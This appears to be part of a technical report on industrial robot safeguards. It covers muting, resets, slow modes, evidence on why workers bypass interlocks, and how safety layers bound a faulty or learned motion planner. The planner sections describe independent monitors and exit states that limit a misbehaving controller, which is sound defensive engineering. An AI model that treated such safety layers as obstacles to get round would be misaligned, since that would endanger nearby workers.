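The simplest addition is a pair of interlocked swing doors beside the conveyor. The load passes between them, and pushing either one open stops the machine. DGUV recommends them where people work near the opening, because a narrow gap keeps people out of the cell but can crush someone standing beside a heavy pallet. With the doors, the gap can be 500 mm or wider, enough for a person to stand in safely.

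Laser scanners can do the same without doors. Von Pfeil describes two scanners that together monitor a vertical field across the whole opening, while distance sensors measure the position and width of the load. The controls then open only that part of the field. For the 0.5 m load, the gap would be slightly wider than the load, and a person walking beside it would still stop the robot. According to von Pfeil, this can reach performance level d. For loads of different heights, DGUV recommends measuring each load's height and opening the field only to that height.

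SICK's *Safe Material Flow* (2022) describes a light curtain that uses pattern recognition to distinguish people from evenly shaped objects. SICK recommends it for medium-sized rectangular loads such as large parcels. The curtain needs no muting sensors, but a sack or a loosely stacked pallet would presumably be harder to recognise.

Another method replaces the muting sensors with a signal from the conveyor's controls. Leuze calls its version smart process gating. The controls send the signal when the load is less than 200 mm from the curtain, and the curtain stays muted if something interrupts its beams within four seconds of the signal. At 0.2 m/s, the load should arrive within one second. If it stalls just after the signal, the curtain would stay muted for anything that interrupts the beams in the remaining time, so safety depends on the load leaving no room for a person. It also depends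 on the controls sending the signal at the right moment, which matters more if a planner directs the flow of material.

The controls can also mute a curtain while the robot is away, without having to recognise the load. *Customizing Light Curtain Configuration* gives the example of a bin for rejected parts, which a worker can reach into while the robot is elsewhere. The curtain becomes active again when the robot comes near. This removes the motive for bypass even when a person rather than a pallet has to pass the curtain, but safety-rated sensors then have to track the robot's position, because it becomes part of the safety function.

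## How can people clear faults and restart a robot without bypassing its safeguards?

Muting lets pallets into the cell, but when a part jams, somebody still has to go in and pull it out. Respondents to IFA's survey named fault clearance more often than any other task that leads to bypassing. The worker loses production time while she is inside, and more while she resets and restarts the robot. Sometimes she also needs the arm to move while she stands next to it, which the safeguard is there to prevent.

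### Why the reset is manual

Neither the light curtain nor the door switch can detect a person who is already inside the cell. The manual reset therefore requires someone to check that the cell is empty before the robot restarts.

The distance rules can widen the gap between the light curtain and the robot. If a heavy robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop, its curtain must be at least 0.96 m away to allow for a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. That leaves almost a metre of floor where a person can stand beside the robot without interrupting a beam.

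PLCnext, the help site for Phoenix Contact's controllers, summarises the reset rules in the older edition of ISO 13849-1. The reset needs its own hand-operated device and may work only while all the safety functions and safeguards are in order. The reset must not itself cause any movement. It takes effect when the person lets go of the button, so a jammed or taped-down button can't keep resetting the robot. A comparison table from IBF shows that the 2023 edition has separate clauses for reset and restart.

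The reset button belongs outside the danger zone, in a place with a clear view of the zone. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 also covers how far away such controls must be so that a person inside the cell, standing next to the arm, can't reach through the fence and press reset.

Within these limits, the designer chooses where to put the reset button. Omron's *Let's Get Practical* gives the example of a cookie-handling robot whose start and reset buttons are on an operator panel. The designers chose that location based on the risk assessment and on where operators would be standing when they needed the buttons. A button beside the door saves walking, but if the fixture blocks the view from there, the person pressing it has to guess whether the cell is empty.

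The EU Machinery Directive lets a machine such as a robot restart by itself after a stop in automatic mode if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. ISO lists two clauses of its 2025 robot standard as meeting this section of the directive. One of them covers restart interlocks, which keep a robot stopped until somebody resets it. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 revision changed the requirements for these interlocks and for the reset.

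IEC 62046, the standard on using light curtains and scanners, has separate clauses for restart interlocks and for machines that the protective device itself restarts. Whether a robot cell needs a manual reset depends mainly on how much of the cell the sensors cover.

### Leaving a fully monitored area

Suppose a scanner covers the whole floor around the robot, and the arm stops when a worker steps in to take out a finished part. Once she steps back out, the robot can resume by itself if the sensors are working, they detect nobody anywhere the arm could hurt someone, and her presence was the only reason for the stop. If somebody has pressed the emergency stop in the meantime, that stop needs its own reset.

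Scanner errors matter more when the robot is waiting to resume than when a person is walking in. In the earlier example, the scanner missed a dark trouser leg in about one sweep out of 900. A missed sweep delays the stop by 30 milliseconds if the person is approaching, but it could start the robot if the robot is waiting to resume. If the person stands still for 10 seconds during that wait, the scanner makes 333 sweeps, and the chance that it misses her at least once is about 31%.

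The robot should wait until the area has been clear for some time, because the scanner can randomly miss a person in a single sweep. A one-second wait requires 33 clear sweeps in a row, which practically rules out random misses. Waiting doesn't help if the scanner misses the person every time, for example because a parts bin hides her legs or she has climbed onto the fixture. A shin-height scanner alone therefore can't fully monitor an area that contains anything to stand on or behind.

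### A fenced cell with blind spots

In a fenced cell, the robot must not move until everyone who went in has come out. The door switch doesn't detect whether anyone is still inside, and the person at the reset button may not be able to see the back of the cell.

Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* describes the usual solution, which ISO 13849-1 also suggests. A second button is inside the cell, at the spot people can't see from outside. The worker presses it to confirm that nobody is there, walks out, closes the door and presses the reset button outside. The controls accept the reset only if she does this within a set time.

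If she has to walk 8 m at 1.6 m/s and spends 3 seconds on the door, she needs 8 seconds. A time limit of 15 seconds would give her a reasonable margin. A two-minute limit would give somebody else enough time to go behind the fixture after she has checked it. With a limit of only 8 seconds, she will often be late and have to go back in, and after a few shifts like that she may look for a way to keep the inner button pressed permanently.

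Fortress Safety, which sells this equipment, suggests using badges instead of buttons to confirm that the same person did both steps. But a badge accounts only for the person who uses it, and four people were in the robot station at Ajin when the robot restarted. Personal keys work better for a group, if everyone takes a key from the panel before going in and the robot can't restart until every key is back.

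ISO 12895, a new standard at the final draft stage from the committee that DIN runs, sets criteria for when a person's whole body can get into a machine and whether she could remain there undetected. The first measure it lists is to prevent access, for example with smaller openings. Others include sensors that detect people inside, obstacles that leave no room to stand, timed resets in sequence, and a function that blocks the reset while somebody is in the cell.

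IBF Solutions describes the standard as putting particular emphasis on sensors, but Fortress Safety points out that they may be impractical or too expensive in large or dusty areas. Sloping a surface where a person might otherwise stand is cheap and can't cause a false alarm.

The draft also lists a warning before the robot starts. The warning has to last long enough for someone in the cell to react and get out. If the farthest corner is 6 m from the exit, a person there needs perhaps 2 seconds to realise what the horn means and about 4 more to walk out. A 6-second warning adds just over a minute to a shift with 12 jams, but almost 6 minutes to one with 58 needless stops. An unreliable safeguard therefore also increases the time lost to restart warnings.

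### A robot that has stopped by itself

A halted robot is easiest to misjudge when the cause is a fault, such as a lost sensor signal or an overheated drive. Because nobody has opened a door, there may be no protective stop. The arm may just be waiting for the missing signal, and it will start moving again when the signal arrives.

Workers can trigger the signal that sets a stopped machine moving again, either by fixing the fault or by accident, as in the palletiser deaths in Massachusetts and Western Australia. Neither machine needed a restart command, because its controls had stayed in automatic operation.

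*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes a death at a Ford factory in Michigan where robots fetched parts from shelves. On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system had a problem, and a worker named Robert Williams went into the storage racks to get parts himself. A robot struck and killed him. A robot waiting for its next order looks just like one that a safeguard has stopped.

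The worker should trigger a protective stop before she touches anything, usually by opening the interlocked door. Before the robot moves again, she needs to know that the cell is empty, what caused the fault and whether it is gone. She also needs to know where the arm is and what it is holding. If the arm stopped halfway into the fixture and the program restarts from its first step, the arm may move straight into the clamps. It is safer to move the arm slowly to a known position first.

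Cutting the power doesn't remove every danger. The standard on unexpected start-up, which BSI publishes in Britain, also covers stored energy, for example in a raised load or a compressed spring. If a jammed part is the only thing holding a spring-loaded clamp open, the clamp will snap shut when the operator pulls the part out.

If the fault is in the safeguard, a reset must not clear it. A broken door switch keeps the line down until somebody replaces it, so a plant should keep a spare nearby.

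### Where the time goes

In the 2006 German study, people estimated that clearing a fault takes 59% longer with the safeguard working. That covers the whole job, not just the reset. The next table divides the 45-second stop from the earlier example into invented steps:

| Step | Time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the stop | 15 s | A signal lamp that people can see from their workplace |
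| She walks to the cell | 12 s | A reset button on the side where people work |
| She checks that the cell is empty | 8 s | Better lighting, or a fixture that doesn't block the view |
| She presses reset and start | 2 s | Both buttons on one panel |
| The robot powers up and gets back to speed | 8 s | Drives that stay powered while a safety function monitors the standstill |

Only the 8-second visual check protects anyone. Halving the time for all the other steps would cut each stop from 45 seconds to 26.5 without shortening the check, and the 58 needless stops would take about 26 minutes a shift instead of 43.5. Automatic restart saves more time, but it removes the check.

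### Working near a moving arm

A faster reset doesn't help a technician who needs to see the arm move. In the Quebec trial, five of the seven safeguards rated "High" for probability of bypassing concerned adjusting a conveyor's speed, teaching the robot, clearing a jam and two kinds of troubleshooting. For three of these five, the practitioners marked that the safeguard had to be removed because no operating mode existed for the task.

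A special mode can make such a bypass unnecessary by letting the robot move with the door open while other limits replace the door's protection. Under the Machinery Directive, selecting this mode must disable all other modes, dangerous functions may run only while somebody keeps operating a control, and the risk must be lower than in normal operation. Triggering one of the machine's sensors, on purpose or by accident, must also not start a dangerous movement. This last condition addresses how the two palletiser accidents happened.

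The practice with robots is to lower the risk by limiting the arm's speed to 250 millimetres per second (0.25 m/s). Suppose the technician takes half a second to react to an unexpected movement, and the arm then needs 0.1 seconds to respond and brakes at 2.5 m/s². At 1 m/s, the arm travels 80 cm before it stops. At 0.25 m/s, it travels 16 cm. It could still hit her hand if she is working closer than that, but with one-sixteenth of the energy it would have at 1 m/s.

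*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests reducing the speed to, for instance, a quarter of full speed. That would slow a robot that normally moves at 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s, but one that moves at 4 m/s would still move at 1 m/s, so a fixed limit of 0.25 m/s is the better rule for robots.

The technician stops the arm with a three-position enabling device, a handheld switch. The robot can move only while she keeps the switch in the middle position. It stops both when she lets go and when she squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. After a hard squeeze, she has to release the switch completely before the middle position works again. ISO's robot standard refers to a separate IEC standard for these switches.

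The enabling device only permits movement, and a separate command has to start it. With hold-to-run control, the arm moves while the operator presses a direction key and stops when she releases it. If the safety layer handles the signal from the switch, a faulty planner can't keep the arm moving after she lets go. The device protects only the person holding it, so a colleague who enters the guarded area with her needs one too.

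Running the robot slowly doesn't help diagnose every fault. If parts jam 12 times in an eight-hour shift and the robot takes 10 seconds per cycle, there is one jam in about 240 cycles. At a quarter of the speed, a worker would have to watch for 2 hours and 40 minutes to see one, and a part that slips only at full speed might not jam at all. The worker would be tempted to override the door switch and watch the arm at production speed. A camera above the fixture would record the next jam while the door stays closed.

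### Who may select a mode

Because a special mode changes what the door does, choosing the mode is a safety function. ISO/TR 22053, a 2021 technical report, gives guidance on systems that require people to identify themselves before selecting a mode. For example, a worker presents a badge, and the controls check a database for the modes she may use. The report describes this as a measure against human error when people aren't attentive in a danger zone, and it leaves their qualifications and competence to the plant.

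Who has permission to use each robot mode affects the motive to bypass safeguards. If only one technician per shift can select the slow mode and the cell jams 12 times, the operators will either wait for her or borrow her badge. A plant could let every trained operator move the arm slowly to free a part, and reserve the modes with fewer limits for specialists.

The Quebec researchers also mention controls that let a worker change how the safeguards behave for a particular job, such as clearing a jam or teaching a robot, and then lock that setting. They suggest this as an alternative to lockout for work that needs power. The worker's protection then depends on the control system, whereas padlocking the isolator off removes the energy altogether.

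### When a robot loses its authorisation

A robot may also have to stop because it no longer has permission to act, for example when an operator withdraws a learned planner's authority over the arm. This differs from a fault or a hazard because the action may be safe but unauthorised. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that engineers define approved exit states for such cases, meaning the conditions in which the robot should end up.

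Stopping at once isn't always best. If the welding robot is carrying a hot part over the conveyor, an immediate halt leaves the part hanging there, and somebody has to go in and remove it. The robot could avoid this by putting the part in a tray before it stops. Existing tools, including PackML (a standard set of machine states from the packaging industry), may already define some ways to leave a task partway through, but Gill-Lakhowal says engineers should verify that they cover every case. The 2025 robot standards partly address this with the normal stop. According to IBF Solutions, this stop should happen safely, for instance without dropping the load, and is meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

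Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. If the robot does the wrong thing during 5% of its cycle, 60 random tests have about a 95% chance of finding the problem, but about 300 are needed for the same chance if it does so during only 1% of the cycle.

A protective stop has to take priority over an exit movement, as it does over any other movement. If the planner is the reason for withdrawing authority, it shouldn't carry out the exit. A short fixed program that sets down the load would be easier to check, and it would leave the arm in a known position for the restart.

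## Do safeguards that cost less output get bypassed less?

Slower approaches, better forecasts, muting and quicker restarts all reduce the output lost to a safeguard. The hope is that installing such a safeguard, with no other changes at the plant, will reduce bypassing. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on robots or any other industrial machine. The studies of graded slowing and prediction measured output and distances, not bypassing. Haghighi collected 82 measures for preventing bypassing from the literature, but describes research directly on the subject as limited.

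### How to test it

Suppose a plant converts some of its cells to graded slowing, and the share of those cells with a bypass falls from 30% to 18% in a year. On the unchanged cells it falls from 30% to 25%, perhaps because a new safety manager has arrived. The new safeguard then accounts for only 7 of the 12 points:

effect = change on converted cells − change on comparison cells = −12 − (−5) = −7 points

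Researchers should randomly choose which cells within each plant get the new safeguard, so that the cells with and without it have the same managers. Otherwise, the plants that buy it will probably be the ones whose managers already object to bypassing. Both groups of cells also need switches that are equally hard to bypass, because new equipment often comes with coded switches, which are harder to bypass.

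The number of cells needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p is the share of cells with a bypass under the old safeguard and q is the share under the new one. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If p is 27%, about the level in the IFA survey:

| Share with a bypass under the new safeguard | Reduction | Cells needed in each group |
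|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | Half | 135 |
| 18% | A third | 334 |
| 21% | Just over a fifth | 791 |

Inspectors would mostly find permanent bypasses, which affect about 10% of machines. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 430 cells per group. It would be better if the cell controls in both groups also monitored the door switches for signs of short bypasses. Plants are reluctant to change cells that have passed acceptance testing, so new cells would be easier to include in the study.

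Parker, Brosseau and colleagues (2009) have already run a smaller trial of machine safety, reported in *A Randomized, Controlled Intervention of Machine Guarding and Related Safety Programs*. They randomly assigned 40 small metalworking firms in Minnesota to two groups. Every firm received a report on its deficiencies, and one group also received four hours of training. The researchers scored the guarding on 10 to 25 randomly chosen machines in each firm, and a year later they scored a new sample in 37 of the firms. The average score rose from 63% to 68% with the training and from 64% to 68% without it, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

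Since all the firms received the report, the trial can't show how much they would have improved without it. The firms with the lowest scores gained the most, but chance could explain part of that, because a more ordinary score tends to follow an unusually low one. The trial tested advice and training, not changes to safeguards.

### A new guard for table saws

American table saws are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The blade sticks up through a flat table, and the traditional guard was a hood bolted on as one unit with the parts that keep the blade from throwing wood back at the user. The hood makes some cuts impossible, such as a groove that goes only partway through the wood, so people took off the whole unit. Since January 2010, the industry's voluntary standard has required a modular guard whose parts come off separately.

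The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Table Saw Update* (2019) covers injuries from 2017. The guard was off in 91 of 102 cases (89%) on saws with the old design and in 22 of 25 cases (88%) on saws with the new one. The cases include only people who got hurt, so the similar percentages don't show that the redesign achieved nothing.

If sawing without a guard is ten times as dangerous as sawing with one, the two percentages imply that people removed the old guard for 45% of their sawing and the new one for 42%. But if the new guard protects better, so that sawing without it is 20 times as dangerous as sawing with it, the 88% implies that people removed it for only 27% of their sawing. The injury figures are therefore compatible with almost no change in how often people removed the guard or with a large one, even before allowing for chance in a sample of 25.

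The injury rates are also inconclusive. CPSC estimated that in 2017 there were 61 injuries per 10,000 saws with the old guard and 8 per 10,000 with the new one. By then, 3.9 million of the 6.9 million saws in use had the new guard, so the overall rate should have fallen by nearly half. But CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) reports an overall rate of 34.7 per 10,000 in 2010 and 38.1 in 2017, with no significant trend up to 2021.

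Investigators couldn't determine the type of guard in about 5,200 of the 2017 injuries. Even if all of these involved the new guard, its rate would be about 22 per 10,000, about a third of the old guard's. The estimated number of saws in use may be wrong, since it came from sales figures and assumed lifetimes. CPSC's staff could not explain the conflict, and ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule* still describes it as a source of uncertainty.

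Early reports on the new table saw guard were too optimistic. Pro Tool Reviews' *Power Tool Institute (PTI) on Table Saw Safety Standards* said there had been no reported blade injuries on more than 800,000 saws with the guard. The institute, a trade group of saw makers, later analysed 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015. CPSC reports that 35% involved saws with the new guard, and that more than half of those users had removed it.

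CPSC's *Table Saw Blade Guard Survey* (2016) suggests why the redesign may have had little effect. Of 200 owners of saws with the new guard, 31% removed it often or always. When asked why they had ever removed it, 82% said some cuts were difficult or impossible with it on, and 44% said it blocked their view. Only 22% said it slowed cutting, although 7 of the 22 professionals gave that reason. The owners were volunteers, and the survey had no comparison group with the old guard.

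Owners who had to fit the guard themselves were also more likely to remove it often or always (36%) than those whose saw came with it fitted (16%). Perhaps people leave a guard on if it was there from the start, but the difference may instead arise because experienced woodworkers buy saws that need assembly.

Many of these people cut wood as a hobby, not on a production line. The case is therefore more useful as a warning about redesigns that leave the main motive for bypass in place than as a measure of how preserving output would affect bypassing in a factory.

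### Doors and light curtains

The IFA survey gives some indirect evidence from industry. DGUV reports how many respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypass each type of safeguard:

| Type of safeguard | Frequently | Permanently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked doors | 39.1% | 6.3% | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 27.7% | 4.4% | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers | 13.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |

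DGUV explains this by saying that people generally find protective devices less of a hindrance. This fits the idea that convenience reduces bypassing, since a worker can reach through a light curtain without opening anything. But these figures are shares of respondents, not of safeguards, and a plant may have more doors than curtains. Suppose it has ten doors and one curtain, each with a 5% chance of being bypassed. There is then a 40% chance that at least one door is bypassed, compared with 5% for the curtain, even though workers treat both types the same.

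Differences in how hard the safeguards are to bypass could also explain the gap. Someone with a spare actuator can defeat many door switches in seconds, while bypassing a light curtain may require rewiring it or changing its settings, which a safety officer is also less likely to notice. The kind of task matters too. Opening a fixed guard takes tools and therefore more time than opening a door, yet fewer respondents reported frequent bypassing of fixed guards, presumably because plants put them where people rarely need to go.

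The last row also includes two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats, so 14.9% isn't a figure for light curtains alone. The survey had no separate question about graded slowing, so the figure doesn't measure that either.

### Has bypassing declined?

Of the respondents, 57.3% thought that people bypassed safeguards on fewer machines than ten years earlier, 24.2% saw no change and 18.5% saw an increase. Most respondents were safety professionals, who may be inclined to think that their own work over the decade had reduced bypassing.

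The drop from 37% in 2006 to 27.2% in the later survey can't confirm their impression, because the first figure is a share of safeguards and the second is a share of machines. The later survey's figure for wood and metalworking, 39.6% of machines, is a closer match. If every machine had two safeguards, as in the earlier example, bypassing 37% of safeguards would affect between 37% and 74% of machines, so the change in metalworking could be anything from a slight rise to a fall of nearly half.

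Even a real decline in bypassing wouldn't show that more convenient safeguards caused it. Over the same period, standards began to require switches that are harder to bypass, and accident insurers campaigned against bypassing.

### Managers and machines

In the same survey, respondents reported more bypassing where their superiors tolerated it. They estimated that it affected 33% of machines at these companies, compared with 22.9% at the others. For permanent bypasses, the figures were 10.9% and 5.7%. Respondents from companies where superiors tolerated bypassing were also about twice as likely to know of an accident caused by it (36.8% compared with 17.9%).

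Part of this difference may come from how the survey measured tolerance. It asked whether a superior had known about a bypass, and the more machines people bypass, the more likely a superior is to find out about one. Company size explains much less. Small firms have more bypassing and more tolerant superiors, but by a rough calculation they make up 16% of the tolerant group and 12% of the rest. That gap accounts for less than one of the ten points.

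DGUV found that companies that tolerate bypassing consider the problem far less often when they buy equipment, so some of the apparent effect of management's attitude could come from worse safeguards. Even a good safeguard can be bypassed from the start. About a fifth of respondents (21.3%) had seen a manufacturer's own staff bypass safeguards in their company. In several cases, the fitters explained how to do it or the machine arrived with substitute actuators.

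Even if managers' attitudes caused the whole difference, making every manager strict would still leave bypasses on 22.9% of machines. IFA gives weight to both machine design and managers' attitudes. DGUV names shortcomings in a machine's safety concept as the most common reason for bypassing. But Stefan Otto, who wrote the survey report, calls superiors the best protection until user-friendly, tamper-proof devices have reached every workplace, according to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022).

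Asked what helps to prevent bypassing, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards and 66.9% chose a clear commitment by management. "Intelligent" covered both cameras that distinguish people from machinery, which might remove a motive for bypassing, and controls that detect a bypass, which make it harder to hide. It is unclear which of these respondents had in mind. Fewer (41.5%) chose ergonomic safeguards that are easier to operate, an option closer to the idea of preserving output. The survey recorded what people expected to work and did not compare bypassing in companies with and without these safeguards.

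### Interlocks in British machine shops

*Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, commissioned by the British safety regulator, HSE, looked at computer-controlled machine tools. Managers and operators both regarded bypassing interlocks as the norm. They associated it with setting up, testing new programs, clearing metal chips and removing rough edges from workpieces. HSE warns that the research was small and may not apply to the whole industry.

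Procter, who runs a company that makes guards, writes in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* that some operators said they could produce more by smoothing one part of a workpiece while the machine cut another. A quicker restart wouldn't remove this motive, because the operator wants to work while the machine is moving. Graded slowing might remove it, if the robot could keep working at a safe speed beside the operator.

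Procter also reports complaints about poor visibility, which gets worse as chips mark the clear panels. Interlocks tended to be easier to bypass on older machines and on manual machines converted to computer control. HSE found that bypassing was common on partly computerised machines, so how easy the interlocks were to bypass may have mattered as well as the benefit to production.

Dyson (2015) reports in *Machinery interlock standard changes* that, in HSE's experience, bypassing often recurs in the same organisations. The cause could be managers or habits that enforcement didn't change, but the firms may also have kept the same awkward machines.

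### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

Workers might leave a convenient safeguard on but become less careful because they trust it. Psychologists call this risk compensation. SawStop table saws, for example, stop the blade within milliseconds when it touches skin. According to Popular Woodworking, their owners touch the blade about three times as often as users of other saws.

SawStop users may be taking more risks, but there are other possible reasons. Touching a SawStop blade sets off the brake, which is hard to overlook, while someone who nicks a finger on an ordinary saw may not tell anybody. People who buy such an expensive saw may also use it more.

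More contacts don't necessarily mean more harm. CPSC projected that this technology would reduce the risk of injury by 70% to 90%. If that reduction applied to each contact, three times as many contacts would still cause 10% less harm than before at the lower figure and 70% less at the higher one. Risk compensation could therefore cancel most of the benefit or leave most of it intact.

The British operators, by contrast, believed they could work safely without guards by keeping their distance and running the machine slowly. If they really did this, some might become less careful once the guard was back. But people tend to overrate their own caution, and operators in the 2006 German study rated the added danger of a bypass much lower than inspectors did.

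None of this evidence measures how people behave around robots. Workers who get used to an arm slowing down for them might stand closer to it or reach in faster. A trial that measures bypassing could check for this by also recording workers' distance from the arm over several months.

### How large could the effect be?

The reasons people give for bypassing safeguards suggest a rough upper limit on how much bypassing a time-saving design could prevent. Saving time accounted for 23% of the replies to Suva's inspectors in Switzerland and 43% of the answers in the 2006 German study. If these shares also apply to bypassed machines, and a new design removes every bypass motivated by time, the share of machines with a bypass would fall from 27.2% to 21% using the Swiss figure, or to 15.5% using the German one.

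Real designs would probably achieve less, because they recover only part of the lost time and some workers would keep bypassing safeguards out of habit. The evidence doesn't rule out an effect of zero.

A design could exceed these limits if it also let people do a job that the old safeguard made impossible, as most of the bypassed safeguards in the Quebec trial did. A slow mode for troubleshooting could remove that motive for bypass, but a faster reset could not. If the Swiss figure is more accurate, a trial of a faster reset would need about 790 cells in each group to have a good chance of detecting even the largest possible effect.

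## Do these designs weaken the limit on a misbehaving planner?

A safeguard also has to limit the harm a robot can do when its planner commands the wrong motion. A fence with an interlocked door does this simply, because no command can move the arm while the door is open. The designs that preserve output let the arm keep moving near people. Their limit on harm depends on measurements and calculations, some of which the planner can influence.

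### A bound that covers every command

If the robot may not touch anyone, the bound is that the arm is at rest before it and a person meet, whatever the planner commands. If it may touch people, its energy at contact has to stay below a harm limit. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, express both cases in one condition that must hold at all times:

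no contact is possible, or E ≤ E_max

E is the robot's kinetic energy, and E_max is zero if the robot may not touch anyone. Otherwise, E_max is set at 0.265 J for a hand that can move away freely, 0.014 J for a clamped hand, and 0.001 J for a fork near an eye. If the effective mass of the part of the arm that makes contact is 4 kg, these limits allow speeds up to 0.36, 0.08 and 0.02 m/s, respectively.

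Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved the no-contact version for wheeled robots, using software that checks every step of a proof. They call it passive safety. In their model, the robot makes a new decision at least every T seconds. It may always brake. It may accelerate along a new curve only if its distance d from every obstacle satisfies

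d > v²/2a + wv/a + (A/a + 1)(AT²/2 + T(v + w))

Here v is the robot's speed, a is its braking rate, A is its highest acceleration and w is the highest speed of an obstacle. The first two terms cover the distance the robot and the obstacle travel while the robot brakes from its current speed. The last term adds the distance for one cycle of full acceleration and the extra braking it requires.

The proof is by induction and uses the same principle as SARA shield. The robot starts at rest and accepts a command only if it could still brake in time afterwards. The proof requires knowing only how hard the robot can accelerate, not how the planner chooses its commands.

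With A set to zero, the formula is the same as the separation distance in the robot standard without the allowances for intrusion and position errors. The standard formula therefore covers only commands that don't speed the arm up. Allowing for acceleration of 2.5 m/s², which raised the distance in the earlier example to 1.69 m, also lowers the highest speed at each distance:

| Measured distance | Highest speed if the planner doesn't accelerate | Highest speed for any command |
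|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.41 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.62 m/s | 0.39 m/s |
| 1.4 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.76 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.49 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| 3.0 m | 2.17 m/s | 1.92 m/s |

The penalty is about 0.24 m/s at every distance, because the arm can gain 0.25 m/s in the 0.1 seconds before the safety layer reacts.

Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions that allow for sensor and drive errors. They point out that a proof can't show whether its model is realistic, for example whether people stay below the assumed speed. Passive safety also lets a robot stop anywhere, even in front of somebody moving too fast to avoid it.

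### Why graded slowing can keep the bound

Pupa and colleagues' controller slows the arm in a separate layer beneath the planner. This layer multiplies the speed along the planned path by a factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose the planner commands a 3 m/s swing at a worker who is 1.4 m away. Under the limits that apply to every command, the lower layer cuts the swing to 0.76 m/s. If the planner repeats the command as she comes closer, the permitted speed keeps falling and reaches zero at about 0.65 m. A misbehaving planner could keep moving the arm toward her at the highest permitted speed for the whole shift, which would frighten her and waste working time, but the arm would still be at rest before she could touch it. A hard stop based on the same formula gives the same bound but less output.

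Pupa and colleagues' calculation may have no solution if a person suddenly appears from behind a fixture. They write that it always has one, because a factor of zero stops the arm, but the calculation also includes the arm's acceleration limits. An arm that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s² can lose only 0.25 m/s in a tenth of a second, so the factor can't drop to zero at once. When there is no solution, the safety layer needs a plain command to brake as hard as possible.

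### What each design has to trust

**Graded slowing** needs an up-to-date distance measurement, whereas a hard stop needs only a yes or no. If the measurement freezes at 2.0 m while a worker keeps walking toward the robot for half a second, she will be 1.2 m away, but the safety layer will still permit 1.24 m/s instead of 0.58 m/s. An inspector who tests the cell with a stopwatch at one or two distances may miss this kind of fault.

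*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) measured how an outdated position affects a filter that keeps an arm away from nearby objects. The filter kept 82% of its benefit when an object had moved 25 mm from its recorded position, and 28% when it had moved 50 mm. A rule with 0.3 m of allowance for a person would tolerate a larger error, but its benefit could still disappear quickly once the error exceeds the allowance.

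The planner can also affect the measurement, because it moves the arm. The arm or a large load may block the camera's view of the worker, and the safety layer then cannot measure her distance.

**Prediction** relies on people moving as they did in the calibration data. The robot's own behaviour can change how they move, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrate in rounds, and Binny gives conditions under which such rounds converge. These methods suit a planner that engineers change in deliberate steps, but if a planner suddenly becomes erratic, there is no time to record how people respond. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* notes that methods which recalibrate during operation need a long warm-up period.

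The failure rate that Thumm and colleagues calculated also assumes a well-behaved planner. The rate is low mainly because the simulated arm was rarely near the person, and a bound that must hold for every command can't depend on that.

Forecasting is only one source of error. When the researchers assumed worst-case movement but kept the camera's position measurements, at least one joint was still outside its sphere in 0.29% of the checks.

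A margin that changes with the forecast's uncertainty, like the one Busellato and colleagues use, also assumes that the model estimates its uncertainty accurately. If the model is confident but wrong, the margin shrinks even though the robot needs it.

**Muting** depends on sensors that material sets off. They can detect that a long enough load triggered them in the right order, but not why it is there. A planner that also runs the conveyor therefore decides how often muting happens. In the earlier example, 96 pallets kept the curtain muted for 12.8 minutes a shift. A planner that mistakenly moved a pallet through the opening once a minute would keep the curtain muted for 64 minutes. Each load would still block the opening, so the bound might hold every time, but any gap beside the load would be open five times as long.

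**Automatic restart** removes a person who would have looked into the cell. That person mainly checks that nobody is inside, but may also notice that the arm is pointing the wrong way or that this is the fifth stop in ten minutes. With automatic restart, the planner gets control back whenever the sensors report that the area is clear.

Suppose the sensors wrongly report a clear area once in 1,000 restarts. With 58 stops a shift, this error happens about every 17 shifts. If the planner keeps driving at people and causes ten times as many stops, the error happens about every second shift, because the sensors have more chances to fail even though they are as reliable as before.

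Kim and colleagues' soldering robot resumes by itself after a stop, and both its motion control and its safety monitor include neural networks. If the monitor predicts that objects occupy more than 0.1% of the stop zone, it stops the robot. The monitor has its own laser sensor, while the networks that guide the arms use colour cameras, so one dirty lens can't cause errors in both.

This kind of separation is an established idea. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for engineering work, reports that the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy. The usual defence is to build the copies differently.

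### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A scaling layer changes only how fast the arm follows its path. A control barrier function can also change the direction. It is a formula, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

In words, h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The constant α sets how late the filter steps in.

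Take an arm moving in a straight line towards a glass, which it must not approach closer than 0.2 m. If x is the distance to the glass, then h = x − 0.2. This shrinks at the arm's speed v, so the rule becomes

v ≤ α(x − 0.2)

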